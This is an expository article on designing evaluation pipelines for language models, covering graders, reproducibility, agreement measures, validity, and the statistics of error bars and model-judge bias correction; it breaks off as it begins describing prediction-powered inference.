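# Evaluation pipelines for language models: requirements, trade-offs and ways to balance them

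## What an evaluation pipeline is and what is required of it

An evaluation pipeline is the chain of steps that turns a language model's behaviour into a score. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Chatbots, coding assistants and automatic summarisers all use one. Ordinary software tests, which check that a given input yields a given output, work badly for language models because a model can give different answers to the same question and most questions have many acceptable answers. Companies therefore run evaluation pipelines before they release a product, AI developers run them during training, researchers publish the results as leaderboards, and governments have begun to use the results to judge whether a model is dangerous.

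People who use such a score want it to stay the same when someone repeats the test, to agree with a careful human reader's judgment, to measure what it claims to measure, and to cost little. These requirements conflict, and much of the work of designing a pipeline is deciding which ones to relax. There is little settled practice to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards agency NIST took comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

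### From 500 documents to one number

For example, a team has built a feature for summarising long documents and wants to know whether it is good enough to ship. The team collects 500 documents of the kind its customers upload. Each document is an item, one task in the test.

The team then writes the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, such as "Summarise this in 150 words for someone who has not read it." Some features require the model to search a company's files, call other programs, look at the result and try again. For these features, the team also has to settle on a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the score then measures the model and scaffold together.

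A run is one attempt by the model at one item. Because summaries differ from run to run, the team generates five per document, for a total of 2,500. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each summary, for example from 1 to 5 for coherence.

The next step, aggregation, turns the 2,500 marks into one number or a handful of them, and how this is done changes what the score means. Suppose the model produces a good summary of a certain document in 75% of its runs. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75 cubed, or about 42%. Engineers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Anthropic recommends pass^k, the stricter measure, for products whose customers expect a good result every time. The last stage is the report, which gives the score, the model version,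 prompt and grader used to produce it, and how far the score could be off.

### Who or what does the grading

A program is the grader that costs the least money to run. It can check that a summary stays under 150 words or contains the date on which a contract ends, and it returns the same result on the same text every time. But it can fail a correct summary because of its wording. A program that looks for "30 June 2027" will fail a summary that gives the date as the last day of June 2027.

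Human graders handle that easily, and their verdicts usually serve as the standard for the other two kinds, but they are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. The third option is a model judge, a second language model that receives the document, the summary and a rubric (a written marking scheme) and returns a mark. It can handle free wording and grade thousands of summaries in an afternoon, but its marks may change from one run to the next, and people have to grade some of the same summaries to find out how good those marks are.

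This choice stems from a difficulty in grading: the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. A grader therefore has to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing, and the best automatic tools for this are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain one of the most widely used programs for running such tests, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

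They group the ways around it under three headings, and all three have drawbacks. Evaluators can restrict the possible answers until a program can check them, most often by turning the task into multiple choice. The summarising team could show the model four summaries and ask which one fits the document, but this would test whether it can recognise a good summary, not whether it can write one. Evaluators can also grade automatically, with a model judge or with older formulas that count the words a summary shares with a reference text. Counting words can penalise a correct paraphrase and reward a contradiction. "The tenant must leave by summer" shares few words with "the lease ends in June", while "the lease does not end in June" contains every important word of that sentence and contradicts it. The third option is to have people do the grading, which costs money and introduces their own biases.

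### Getting the same score twice

A pipeline is repeatable if the same team can run it again without changes and get the same score. It is reproducible if another team can follow its description and get that score on its own setup. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) takes both ideas from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability requires every condition to stay the same between measurements, whereas in a test of reproducibility at least one condition changes and the experimenter has to name what changed. Belz measures both by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, with a small correction when there are few scores.

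One of Belz's examples is a program that grades essays by language learners. Its makers reported a score of 0.726. Four other teams later obtained seven more scores, from 0.680 to 0.732, some of them while copying the original setup as closely as they could. The coefficient of variation across all eight scores is 3.8%. One team ran the same code, with the same fixed random choices, in two computing environments and got 0.680 and 0.722. Belz advises measuring repeatability first, because only variation beyond that baseline can be attributed to a changed condition.

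Readers can easily confuse "reproduced" and "replicated" because ACM, the main professional society for computing, swapped their definitions in 2020. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the different team obtains it after building everything independently. Reproducibility in the broad sense covers both cases, and both depend on what the first team publishes. Biderman and colleagues ask for the exact evaluation code, and regard publishing the prompts as necessary but insufficient.

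Graders can also be more or less repeatable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) define test-retest reliability as a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. They warn that a judge that always picks the first of two answers would have perfect test-retest reliability as long as the order stayed the same, even though its verdicts would be worthless.

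### Agreeing with people

To measure how closely a model judge agrees with human raters, the team builds a calibration set of summaries that both have graded. The simplest measure is exact match, the share of summaries on which the two verdicts are the same. Here is an invented calibration set of 100 summaries with pass or fail verdicts.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
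| Person: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Exact match is 85%, which sounds respectable. But the judge caught only 10 of the 20 bad summaries, and a judge that passed everything would still have reached 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave passes and fails at their usual rates without reading the text. Here both would say "pass" with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and both would say "fail" with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, for a total of 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. If half the summaries were good and the judge passed half of them, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so kappas from test sets with different proportions of good and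 bad summaries can't be compared directly.

By convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is called moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) also uses this scale. A more useful standard is how well people agree with each other on the same material. Han and colleagues had three experts grade 1,994 answers, found an average kappa of 0.80 between them, and used that as the standard for the model judges.

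When grades are on a scale, researchers often report correlation, which shows whether the judge's marks rise and fall with the human ones but not whether the marks match. A judge that always gives one point less than people do correlates perfectly with them, but if the pass mark is 4, it fails every summary that people rated 4. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, therefore reports correlation for the ordering of systems, mean absolute error (the average distance between judge and human marks) for the level of the marks, and kappa for the pass/fail decision.

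### Measuring the right thing

Validity is the requirement that an evaluation measure the ability or behaviour it is supposed to measure. An evaluation can meet all the earlier requirements and still fail this one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark (a test with a fixed set of items) into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim people then make about the phenomenon. For the summarising team, the phenomenon is whether summaries serve customers, the task is summarising the 500 documents, and the metric is a coherence score. Validity can fail at any point from phenomenon to claim. For example, the documents may be press releases when customers upload contracts, or a coherent summary may give the wrong date.

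Evaluators gather several kinds of evidence for validity because no single number expresses it. They can check whether the items cover all the important parts of the phenomenon, or whether the score predicts a later outcome that matters, such as how often customers rewrite a summary. They can also compare scores across tests. Scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If scores on one correlated with scores on the other no more closely than with scores on a geography quiz, it would be hard to maintain that either measured mathematics rather than a general skill at benchmarks.

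### Telling models apart, and paying for it

A valid score may still be too imprecise to show which of two models is better. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a benchmark separates models by dividing signal by noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst model's scores, divided by the mean score of all models. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, divided by that model's mean score. If a group of models scores between 60 and 70 with a mean of 65, the signal is 0.15. If one model's score averages 65 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio is between 7 and 8. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio falls to 2, and the order of models with similar scores is largely luck.

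They tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts what they call decision accuracy, which is how often small trial models trained on different datasets rank in the same order as large models trained on those datasets. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the ratio and decision accuracy was 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

Cost is easier to work out. If a judge marks each of the 2,500 summaries separately for four qualities, it makes 10,000 judgements. If it reads 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each judgement, it reads 30 million in total. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices for 21 judges, from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens read, so the bill would be between $4.50 and $150, plus a little for the judge's short replies. A human reader who needs five minutes per summary spends about 42 hours on 500 of them, and a careful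 team wants more than one reader. The pipeline must also be fast enough for developers who test every change to their software, since they cannot wait a week for marks.

### A list from software practice

Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, write as engineers at the software company Salesforce who need evaluations to work as quality checks before a release. They list five properties that a practical system must have at the least:

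1. Agreement between judge models. The outcome should hardly change when a company swaps one judge for another, or a feature that passed yesterday may fail tomorrow for no reason of its own.
2. Accuracy. Verdicts must closely match human ones in absolute terms. Correlation is not enough, because release rules are almost always hard thresholds, such as a coherence mark of at least 4.
3. Self-consistency. The same judge should give nearly the same result each time, since this decides how often the team has to run a test before trusting it.
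4. Explainability. A developer should be able to trace a bad mark to its cause, as a log of errors allows in ordinary software.
5. Confidence scores. In place of a bare "5", the system should give a range, for instance one that contains the true mark 90% of the time.

In the terms used above, self-consistency is repeatability, accuracy is human agreement, and agreement between judges is reproducibility with one condition changed. Nguyen and Ghose then build a pipeline based on the list and test it on summaries. The pipeline uses a checklist of yes/no questions and a small trained model that turns the answers into a score.

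The list includes cost only as a consequence of other properties, mainly self-consistency, where repeated testing takes money and delays the release. It omits validity, although the paper opens with the question of how to make tests measure what their makers intend. The closest property is agreement with human raters, which ensures validity only if the raters judged the right quality on the right documents. A pipeline could have all five properties and still pass fluent summaries that customers find useless.

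For the fifth property, a range around one summary's mark shows how far to trust that mark. The team will usually want a range around the overall score as well, and Biderman and colleagues distinguish two things it could measure: how much the score would change if the model tried the same 500 documents again, and how much it would change with 500 other documents from the same source.

### What the score is for

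How much each requirement matters depends on the decision the evaluation informs. An AI developer choosing between checkpoints, or between two sets of training data, needs a test that has little noise and takes little compute, because it will run hundreds of times. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on one science benchmark varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of a single small model, so a one-point lead on that benchmark means very little. A judge that is half a point too strict does no harm if it is equally strict with both candidates.

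At a release gate, the same half point can block a good product. Scores have to agree with people's judgments at the threshold, and repeatability and explanations matter more, since engineers soon learn to ignore a gate that fails at random or without a reason they can act on. Anthropic distinguishes these tests from tests of new abilities. A healthy product passes nearly all of the former, so any drop signals a problem, while tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement.

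People who did not run the test read a public leaderboard, and developers have a financial stake in the result. The leaderboard therefore needs reproducible results, the same test conditions for everyone, and protection from contamination, which happens when a model sees test items or their answers in training, or sees the answers during the test.

When an evaluation informs a safety decision, validity matters more than almost any other requirement. A low score may mean that the model cannot do something dangerous, or only that the evaluators wrote a poor prompt. An average can also hide rare but severe failures. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many times, so one success in a hundred runs may matter more than the mean. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) therefore recommends averages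 for assessing typical use and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

### Where the requirements collide

The main conflicts are these:

- More items and more repeated runs make a score steadier and the bill larger.
- A shorter test saves money but may put the models in a different order.
- Programs grade cheaply and identically every time, but they reject good answers whose wording nobody foresaw.
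- Multiple choice makes grading mechanical and moves the task away from what users ask of the model.
- Replacing human raters with a model judge saves weeks of work and brings the judge's own errors into the score.
- Steps that make a judge more consistent can leave it consistently wrong.
- One fixed prompt for every model is easy to reproduce, but it may understate a model that it happens not to suit.
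- Secret test items guard against contamination and stop outsiders from checking the result.

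## Statistical theory of how many test items and repeated runs a score needs

Adding items and repeating runs both make a score more precise and both cost money, but they reduce different errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects the standard formulas for how much each one helps. Most of these formulas assume that the items are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar items. That assumption is often doubtful, but starting with it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

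### The error of a single score

Suppose a model attempts n items once each, a grader marks every answer 1 or 0, and the model's true success rate is p. A mark of 1 comes up with probability p and lies 1 − p above the true rate. A mark of 0 comes up with probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

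Variances of independent marks add up, so the sum of n marks has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The score is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 500 items and a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.21/500), or 2.05 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is 4.0 points either way. A reported 70% could easily come from a model whose true rate is 67% or 73%. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes 2,000 items, and a margin of one point takes about 8,000.

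Miller asks evaluators to report the number of items and the standard error next to each score. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

### More items or more runs

The variance p(1 − p) has two sources. Some items are harder than others, so the model's chance of success differs from item to item. The model may also pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If x is the chance of success on a given item, the first source (call it "between") is the variance of x across items, and the second ("within") is the average of x(1 − x). For single runs the two add up to p(1 − p). If the evaluator runs each item K times and averages the marks, only the second part shrinks:

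variance of the score = (between + within/K)/n

Using four times as many items divides the whole variance by four, while running each item four times divides only the "within" part by four. For the same number of answers, new items are therefore never worse than repeated runs, but their advantage shrinks as the model's answers vary more between runs. The table compares the two options for a score of 70%, first for a steady model, with a quarter of the variance within items, and then for a wavering one, with two thirds.

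| Design | Answers to grade | Margin, steady model | Margin, wavering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 run each | 500 | ±4.0 points | ±4.0 points |
| 500 items, 4 runs each | 2,000 | ±3.6 points | ±2.8 points |
| 500 items, unlimited runs | no limit | ±3.5 points | ±2.3 points |
| 2,000 items, 1 run each | 2,000 | ±2.0 points | ±2.0 points |

The two-thirds share comes from Miller's worked example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured a share close to the quarter. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%,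 and the most erratic model's by 23%.

These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget first for new items and then for other wordings of the prompt.

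New items aren't free, however. Someone has to write and check them, and on a coding test they also need to be recent enough that no model has trained on them. If an item costs c_item to make and a run costs c_run, the most precise design for a given budget uses

K = √((within/between) × (c_item/c_run))

runs per item. With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, a second run starts to make sense once an item costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. They see a stronger reason for two or three runs, which is that without any repetition nobody can tell how large the "within" part is.

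Repeated runs can also be miscounted as extra items. An evaluator with 500 items and four runs may put n = 2,000 into the simple formula and report a margin of 2.0 points, when the table gives 3.6 for the steady model. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling their runs this way made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for claims about new problems. With correct intervals, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard.

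Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the "within" part. Suppose a model's chances of success on a true/false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always passes an item on which it had a 60% chance and always fails one on which it had a 40% chance. Variation between runs disappears, but variation between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it. The total for a single run is 1/4 in both cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports much the same for real models on a test of code reasoning, where the mix of the two parts changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but the total hardly moved. When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, without first writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends recording the probability it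 gives to the correct option, which removes the "within" part without changing the model's behaviour.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Most evaluations are meant to show which of two models is better, so the evaluator should compare them item by item. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 73% on the same 500 items, and they get different marks on 15% of them, or 75 items. Since the gap is 15 items, B got 45 of those 75 right and A got 30. The difference in marks is then +1 on 9% of all items, −1 on 6% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149, and the 95% margin of error on the three-point gap is 1.96 × √(0.149/500), or 3.4 points.

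An evaluator who has only the two overall scores must add the two separate variances, 0.210 and 0.197, and gets a margin of 5.6 points. Pairing gives a smaller margin because both models tend to fail the same hard items, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. It requires only that the evaluator keep the marks for each item. Here even the paired interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so B's lead could still be due to chance.

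The number of items needed to detect a true gap of size δ in 80% of tests, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the paired difference)/δ²

For the two models above, this comes to about 1,300 items with pairing and about 3,550 without it. Miller's own example, which uses somewhat different assumptions, requires 969 items to detect a three-point gap. This led to the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 items.

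Pairing also changes the choice between adding items and repeating runs. Once the difficulty shared by both models cancels out, much of the remaining error is variation between runs of the same model, which repeated runs reduce. Wang measured both kinds of variation for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded variation between items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be told apart with single runs and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

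This fits with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who asked how precisely a test measures one model. Repeated runs help a lot when a developer is comparing two versions of the same model on a fixed set of items, but a team that wants to know how good one model is at a kind of task should mostly add items. Wang found that run noise tends to be larger than item noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but at 0.2 on the code-reasoning test, item noise was larger even in paired comparisons.

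### Items that share a source

All of this assumes independent items, and many tests break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage or making many variants of one problem. If the summarising team wrote five questions about each of 100 contracts, a model that misread one contract might fail all five of its questions. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

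design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source, and ρ is the correlation between marks on items from the same source. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the 500 questions give about as much precision as 167 independent ones, and the margin of error for a score of 70% grows from 4.0 to 7.0 points.

Miller also gives a clustered standard error, which estimates the effect of related questions from their scores. It was three times as large as the simple standard error on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, almost twice as large on a test that puts the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and only 10% larger on a set of English reading exams.

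Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, kept the number of problems fixed and varied the number of sources. Across repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 school maths problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Drawing problems from few sources mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks picked at random.

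Clustered standard errors are reliable only when the test items come from a fair number of sources. When Qiu resampled whole projects to get an interval for the 40 tasks from two projects, the nominal 95% interval covered the true score 53% of the time. Qiu instead estimates ρ beforehand, from a pilot or from other models' published results, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests for scores that average over single attempts. It worked less well for pass@16, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

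### Very small tests

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that approximates the distribution of an average of many independent marks. The approximation can be very poor when a test has few items. If a model passes all 20 items of a small test, the formula gives √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so the margin of error is zero even though the model could still fail other items.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and known true success rates. The usual 95% intervals assume a bell curve, based on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 items, they contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so less often. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores, did not fix the problem.

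The Wilson interval works better and is just as easy to compute. It contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated from p itself. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely is almost the same. By the same arithmetic, a safety team that sees no harmful answers in 20 independent attempts can rule out only harmful-answer rates above about 16%.

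Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single score on independent items. For small tests with grouped items, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached the right coverage in their simulations. Those simulations drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favors that method. With other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the usual formula.

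### Accuracy on this benchmark and accuracy on such items

Whether the margin should include the "between" part depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items.

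For benchmark accuracy, only the runs can vary, so the variance is within/(nK). For generalized accuracy, the items can vary too, so the variance is the full (between + within/K)/n. For the steady model in the table, with 500 items and four runs each, the margin is 1.0 point for benchmark accuracy and 3.6 points for generalized accuracy. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they differ on such items in general.

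Researchers disagree about how often the narrower target is the right one. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) accepts it for reporting results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang would keep it for special cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are all public, because people nearly always care about the ability the items test. Wang's view seems better for most uses of a score, since hardly anyone chooses a model for its performance on 500 particular questions. Psycholinguists had this argument decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recalls Herbert Clark's 1973 warning about experiments on nouns and verbs, that a difference found for the words on one experimenter's list need not hold for the language as a whole.

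To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives each language model j a capability and each item i an ease, and adds them on the scale of log-odds:

log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = capability_j + ease_i

The fit treats the items' eases as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, rather than as separate facts about each item, and estimates the distribution's standard deviation. Generalized accuracy is the success rate averaged over this distribution. Suppose a model has a capability of 1.4 and the eases have a standard deviation of 2. The model passes an item of average difficulty 80% of the time, an item one standard deviation harder 35% of the time, and an item one standard deviation easier 97% of the time. Its accuracy averaged over all items is about 70%, lower than on the average item, because harder items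 lower its success rate more than easier items raise it.

Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The mixed model gave about the same accuracies as plain averages. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, followed by averages over several runs per item and then the simple formula. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were far too wide because they included variation between items, which does not apply to that measure.

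The fit also shows where the variance comes from. The models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, results for each question varied less between runs, but difficulty varied more between questions. An evaluator with budget for more testing should therefore add items to the table task and runs to the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions the models tended to get wrong.

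The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST notes that the method works when the statistical model is well specified. The simple version above assumes that the eases follow a bell curve and that an item that is hard for one language model is equally hard for the rest, relative to their capability. A language model that is strong in chemistry and weak in physics breaks the second assumption. Evaluators can add terms for known structure, as *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) does for six Gemini models, with one set of random effects for 428 items and another for the nine subtests they belong to. Evaluators can also check how well the statistical model fits the data, which they cannot do with a plain average.

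### A random sample of what?

The most basic objection is that benchmark items are rarely a random sample of any population, and a better model of the items does not solve this problem. Benchmark authors collect exam questions, scrape websites or write what occurs to them. In the same review of 445 articles, Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning items that were easy to get. Miller calls the larger population from which items are assumed to be drawn hypothetical and unseen. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems on a website and acknowledge that treating them as random draws is an idealisation.

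Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that there is usually no single target population, because each application has its own mix of tasks. They reweighted the items of four benchmarks in several ways, for instance by keeping only one representative from each group of items on which models performed similarly. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and some models shifted by as many as five places in a ranking of 14. A standard error doesn't account for these changes, because it measures only the variation from randomly sampling items from one population. It doesn't account for a grader's consistent mistakes either.

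Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias from a skewed sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the bias stayed the same but the intervals narrowed, so the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

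The paper's remedy is to draw the items at random from a list of everything the score is meant to cover. The summarising team can do this by picking 500 documents at random from last quarter's uploads, and its margin of error is then valid, at least for that quarter's documents. Someone building a public test of reasoning has no such list, but can still report benchmark accuracy with a correct interval and show how the ranking changes under other weightings. However, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out, a narrower interval only improves the estimate for more items drawn in the same way, and doesn't show whether those items measure reasoning.

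## Statistical theory of replacing human labels with a model judge

The margins of error in the previous section leave out a grader's consistent mistakes, which don't average out as the test grows. If the summarising team has a model judge grade 100,000 summaries, the team learns very precisely how often the judge passes a summary, but a careful reader might pass a quite different share.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a score

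Suppose people would pass a share θ of a model's outputs. This is the number the team wants. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it passes an output that people would pass. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it fails an output that people would fail. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the share p that the judge passes. On average it consists of the good outputs that the judge recognises and the bad ones that slip through:

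E[p] = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the expected score is 0.6θ + 0.3. If 50 of 100 outputs are good, the judge passes on average 45 of them and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a score of 60%. A second model with a true rate of 60% scores 66%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. The two kinds of mistake cancel on average only for a model with a true rate of 75%, so the score is too high for models below that rate and too low for those above it.

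On the invented calibration set in the first section, the judge has a sensitivity of 75/80, or 0.94, and a specificity of only 0.5. If a bad update cut the true pass rate from 80% to 60%, the pass rate measured by the judge would fall only from 85% to 76%.

A smaller gap still leaves the models in the right order, provided that q1 and q0 are the same for all of them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the order can reverse completely when q1 and q0 differ between models. Suppose the test consists of true/false questions, the judge's own answers serve as the key, and every tested model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions that the judge gets wrong, where each correct answer counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

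The effect was milder with real models. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the key greatly changed the order of the ten highest-ranked models of July 2024. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time and chose its wrong answers at random barely changed the order. How a judge's mistakes relate to the tested models can therefore matter more than how many it makes.

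For the same reason, a high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of each model's outputs could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain to match the human ranking only if their judged scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, and ranking them with the same certainty would take more than 99% agreement on every model.

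### Undoing the distortion

Because the expected score is a straight-line function of θ, the team can solve for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

A raw score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, with q1 and q0 estimated from a calibration set. The correction fails when q0 + q1 = 1, because such a judge passes good and bad outputs equally often and its score contains no information about θ.

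In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, the 95% intervals around the corrected score contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's mistakes cancel out.

The same approach works for marks from 1 to 5, but the team then has to estimate how often the judge gives each of the five marks for each true mark. This requires 20 separate rates instead of two, and people have to grade enough examples of every mark. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare marks or assuming that when the judge is wrong, it usually gives a neighbouring mark.

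### Why human labels limit the precision

The corrected score has approximately this variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs the judge grades, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. Grading more outputs with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two terms come from uncertainty about q1 and q0, which only more human labels can reduce. The denominator magnifies all three terms. For the judge above it is 0.36, which makes the standard error 1.7 times as large.

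Suppose the judge grades outputs with a true pass rate of 50%, and people have labelled 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones. The margin of error is 11.5 points with 500 judge calls and 9.1 points with 10,000, and it would still be 8.9 points with an unlimited number.

Lee and colleagues say about 200 calibration examples are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when this judge passes 30% of an unlimited number of outputs. This case is unusually easy, because a raw pass rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero and the interval extends only upwards. Even so, 200 looks optimistic. Their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels split evenly between good and bad outputs, and getting below 10 points takes about 360 labels. At a true rate of 50%, it takes about 640.

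If the team skipped the judge and averaged its human labels, 384 labels would give the same 10-point interval for a true rate of 50%, so this judge makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming free judge calls. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and just above that threshold the judge helps only when the true rate is near 50%. At 0.9, it helps for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges.

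### Prediction-powered inference

Much of this loss is avoidable if the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates, and ignores how many of the labelled outputs people passed. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information too. It has four steps:

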